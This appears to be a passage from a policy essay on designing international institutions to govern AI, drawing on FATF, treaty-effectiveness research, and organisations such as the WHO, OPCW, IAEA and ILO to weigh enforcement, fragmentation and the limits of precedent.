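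Informal networks are quicker still. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 as a temporary five-year project. By 2021 it had a permanent mandate, a secretariat of 65 and 205 participating jurisdictions, according to Daugirdas and Linos in *Back to Basics* (2023). They examined the networks that scholars had praised in the early 2000s as nimble alternatives to international organisations, and interviewed a dozen negotiators and officials. Most of the networks had since become more like those organisations, admitting more countries and giving their staff more independence.

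FATF broadened because the threat of losing access to American financial markets was not enough to stop money laundering, and it needed support from countries beyond its original members. Russia went from the blacklist in 2002 to full membership in 2003, and two years later supported a Security Council resolution urging every UN member to follow FATF's recommendations. Some European members later wanted to turn FATF into a full treaty organisation, but American negotiators were reluctant, perhaps because the Senate would have had to approve the treaty. In 2021 FATF's executive secretary resigned and warned members to protect the staff's independence.

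The network of national AI institutes could grow the same way, starting with test methods and adding members and permanent staff later. But it lacks FATF's main advantage, which is that losing access to dollars puts a bank in immediate trouble. A developer that ignores the institutes' advice can usually go on selling its model.

Governments can also give existing agencies new tasks. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommends building these agencies' competence in AI instead of creating one body to set standards for every use. By then, the WHO had already begun work on standards for AI in health, and the IAEA on standards for its use in nuclear power. Some older rules need no change, since the health regulations and the chemical weapons ban already apply to pathogens and poisons designed with AI. But no existing agency has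 authority over the training of a general-purpose model, and extending a mandate that far would take almost as much negotiation as a new treaty.

### Evidence on whether treaties work

A quick treaty is of little use if it changes nothing. In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a review in the journal *PNAS* under the title *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They had searched 11 databases and 24,096 records for studies that measured the effects of treaties among more than two countries, and found 224, as Hoffman recounts in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 of these reported their results in enough detail for the team to combine them. The analysis covered 53 treaties, his co-author Mathieu Poirier said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

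The studies measured outcomes as different as trade and child labour. To compare them, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which shows how far a result lies from zero relative to its margin of error. It then looked for patterns across policy areas and treaty designs.

Trade and finance treaties consistently had the intended effects. The team found no significant effect in the intended direction for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea or security. Some results were the opposite of what was intended, such as studies that associated the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with more child labour. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman suggest this may be because repressive governments sign for diplomatic credit and face few consequences afterwards.

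Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design feature associated with better results. Enforcement meant that a court, committee or other authority could impose a specific penalty, such as a fine or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties negotiated by a few countries seemed to do better than those negotiated in a large forum. Researchers found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification, and none when they measured from its entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think the negotiations themselves may change how governments behave.

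These findings weaken the case for copying the WHO's emergency declarations or the OPCW's routine inspections without adding penalties for breaking the rules. They are more favourable to the WMO and the World Bank as models. Trade treaties worked with or without enforcement, possibly because each country can withdraw its own concessions if a partner cheats. Weather services have similar leverage because they can withhold data from one another. The World Bank has a related form of leverage because it can withhold the next payment on a loan.

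*International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the review's protocol, planned comparisons by policy area, enforcement and number of parties, so the team did not pick these comparisons after seeing the results. But 53 treaties across six policy areas is an average of fewer than nine in each, which is weak evidence for a general statement about security treaties. Failing to detect an effect also does not show that there is none. A successful security treaty prevents attacks, and researchers cannot count attacks that never happened. Z-statistics are also a problem, because a tiny effect in a huge study can score as high as a large effect in a small one.

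States also do not join treaties at random. A government may sign because it already intends to behave well, which makes the treaty look effective, or because it is under pressure for behaving badly, which makes the treaty look harmful. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) accepts that this selection bias is a serious problem in measuring effects, but argues that treaties can both attract states that were likely to comply and hold them to their promises later. The same bias affects the finding on enforcement, since governments may accept penalties only when they expect to keep the rules.

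Even the exception for trade is open to dispute. *Big Treaties, Small Effects* examined 27 agreements that the United States concluded with individual countries under a 1934 law. They did not raise total American imports from those countries, though imports of particular products rose sharply. The article also states that the GATT and WTO tariff accords did not increase total trade among their members. Whether trade treaties appear to work depends partly on whether researchers measure total trade or trade in particular products.

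An organisation can also outlive its usefulness. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, classified international economic organisations since 1950. About 52 per cent were functioning, 10 per cent were essentially dead, and 38 per cent were "zombies" that kept their offices open but made little progress towards their goals. Organisations that could attract talented staff and let them make policy independently were more likely to stay active. The location of the headquarters mattered too, because good officials are reluctant to move to some cities. Recruitment is a particular worry for an AI agency, given what AI companies pay their engineers.

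In a later policy brief, Gray proposes judging an organisation by comparing its current meetings and activities with those of earlier years. By that measure, the OPCW's plan to carry out 13 per cent fewer industrial inspections than usual in 2026 is a warning sign but falls some way short of stagnation.

### One AI organisation or several

Governments could put all this work in one AI organisation or divide it among several. The arguments for one body are that it would have more power and cost less. Cihon and colleagues point to the WTO, whose rules are so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with them. Separate bodies can also work against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons to replace the chemicals it banned. Hydrofluorocarbons are powerful greenhouse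 gases, so the protocol hindered work under another environmental treaty until its members amended it in Kigali.

Small countries have the most to gain from a single organisation. A government with two AI specialists cannot send them to meetings in Geneva, Shanghai and San Francisco in the same month, but a rich country or large company can cover all three. If there are several bodies, a powerful state can also move an issue to the one where it expects to win. Developed countries did this with intellectual property, moving it from the UN Conference on Trade and Development to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO. Some policy tools also affect almost every use of AI. If one body limited compute to prevent dangerous training while another distributed it for economic development, the two would need a common policy anyway.

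Supporters of several linked bodies argue that AI governance needs different members for different jobs. The Carnegie Endowment calls this arrangement a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge. Nearly every country could join a scientific panel or a fund, while a few states with advanced AI might agree on security measures that would never pass in a forum of 190 countries. Some bodies could give companies and civil society groups a formal seat. Work could begin without a treaty, and governments could change one part without renegotiating the rest.

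Separate bodies also limit the damage from failure. Cihon and colleagues warn that a badly designed central organisation could be a "fate worse than fragmentation", because it would block better efforts and its public failure would discourage new ones. A central body gives lobbyists a single target. Moving an issue to another forum sometimes helps. Campaigners against landmines left a stalled UN forum and obtained a ban through a separate treaty signed in Ottawa.

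Strict rules may also keep the leading AI countries out of a single AI organisation, but if it weakens the rules to bring them in, it may achieve little. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement kept its legal duties light so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval, but the United States still left.

The dispute is largely about whether separate bodies would learn to cooperate. GATT and overlapping regional trade treaties eventually came together in the WTO, but Cihon and colleagues note that this took decades. They suggest watching whether AI bodies contradict each other, whether they coordinate, and whether anyone fills the gaps between them. So far the gaps reflect the rivalry between the two leading countries, each of which has helped to found a body without the other. If the network of AI institutes and the organisation in Shanghai published conflicting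 safety tests of the same model, smaller countries would have to decide which to believe.

The case for several bodies is currently stronger than the case for one, mainly because there is no single organisation that both the United States and China would accept. It would be much weaker if the two governments agreed on common rules. For now, the bodies could at least use the same definition of an incident and accept one another's test results, which would spare small countries some of the cost of belonging to all of them.

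### Promoting and policing in one body

Promoting a technology can conflict with regulating its safety when one organisation does both. The US Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors until 1974, when Congress split it up, largely because critics thought its enthusiasm for the industry had weakened its safety work. An AI organisation that trained officials, supplied models and promoted their use would face similar pressure if its evaluators found one of those models unsafe.

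But promotion can persuade states to accept policing, as it did at the IAEA. Designers of an AI regime could offer a similar bargain without giving both jobs to the same managers. A separate fund would provide compute only to countries that the inspectorate had listed as meeting their obligations. The fund's staff could then promote AI freely but would have no say over the list.

Incident reporting also conflicts with punishment. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report safety problems, including their own mistakes, to a confidential system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator. The regulator does not learn their names, and it usually waives penalties for those who promptly report an unintentional violation. An engineer at an AI company would be more willing to describe a near miss to an office like this than to an inspector who could recommend sanctions. The protection would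 need limits, as in aviation, where it does not cover crimes or accidents.

A body that evaluates models could also collect incident reports, as long as someone else decided on penalties. People who investigate incidents learn which tests missed the problem, so they should work closely with the people who design the tests. Both jobs also need the same scarce specialists, and Cihon and colleagues point out that separate organisations each have to hire their own machine-learning experts.

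### How much precedent can prove

The analysis above assumes that old organisations hold lessons for a new technology. One reason to doubt this is that designers mostly study organisations that survived. Of 561 intergovernmental organisations that states founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 had ceased to exist by 2015, and security organisations had done so more often than technical ones. The OPCW, WHO, WMO and World Bank all still exist, so studying them alone cannot show whether an elected council or an independent secretariat helped them last, because many of the defunct organisations may have had those too.

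Studying failures is a partial remedy. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under the control of an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected it. One work reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* concludes that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that AI proposals which lock in one country's lead will look equally unfair to its rivals. This lesson applies directly to proposals to allocate votes by compute.

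The conditions in which states founded these organisations may not return. The Bank and the WHO date from the end of a world war, when the United States wanted new institutions and could pay for much of their work. Diplomats finished the chemical weapons treaty just after the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow had already agreed to destroy most of their stocks. The two leading countries in AI, by contrast, both expect large gains from continuing to develop it. A shock can make governments consider proposals they would normally dismiss, as the atomic bomb did between 1944 and 1951, when they seriously discussed international control. But those discussions ended without an agreement, so a future AI disaster would not guarantee one either.

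Critics of an "IAEA for AI" make the related argument that states agreed on the nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree on AI today. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) replies that the main governments agree that frontier AI could threaten national security, though it concedes that scientists have no consensus on future systems. It also answers the objection that software is intangible by arguing that training a frontier model still takes very expensive equipment and a great deal of energy. That argument applies only to the largest projects.

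Frontier AI also differs in who controls it. At the OPCW, WHO and WMO, governments make the commitments and mostly control the activities those commitments cover. Frontier AI is largely in the hands of companies that know more about it than their regulators do. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) lists industry capture and slow diplomacy among the dangers for any AI institution. An international body would lack the companies' knowledge if it shut them out, but giving them votes could let them write their own rules.

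The International Labour Organization, founded in 1919, offers a compromise that none of the four has tried. Each country sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate, and each votes separately. An AI version could seat developers beside independent researchers or consumer groups. The Carnegie Endowment notes that deciding who represents each group, and how strongly, would be a challenge. Most countries have thousands of employers but at most a handful of frontier developers, whose delegate might speak only for the largest.

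Defenders of precedent reply that they want to borrow particular methods, not copy a whole organisation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a way to pause frontier training, draws on nuclear verification, the OPCW's handling of chemical precursors, and the registries and certificates of the WTO and FATF. It also takes lessons in speed from Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines. Such borrowing requires only that AI share a particular problem with these fields, such as how to check a company's claims without taking its secrets, and not that it resemble them overall. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* adds that even a failed comparison can be useful, because we learn from finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

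This is a good answer to the complaint that AI is different, but it does not show that every part will work. Some of the parts that designers most want to borrow, such as challenge inspections and the WHO's contracts for pandemic vaccine, have yet to face a real test. Routine inspections, emergency declarations and the daily exchange of weather data have been used for decades, and designers can study their failures.

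Parts of these organisations can also stop working when designers copy them without the conditions they relied on. Brief inspections suit chemical plants because traces can remain there, and unofficial reports suit diseases because outsiders can see them. A designer who borrows either method for AI also has to supply the condition that made it work.
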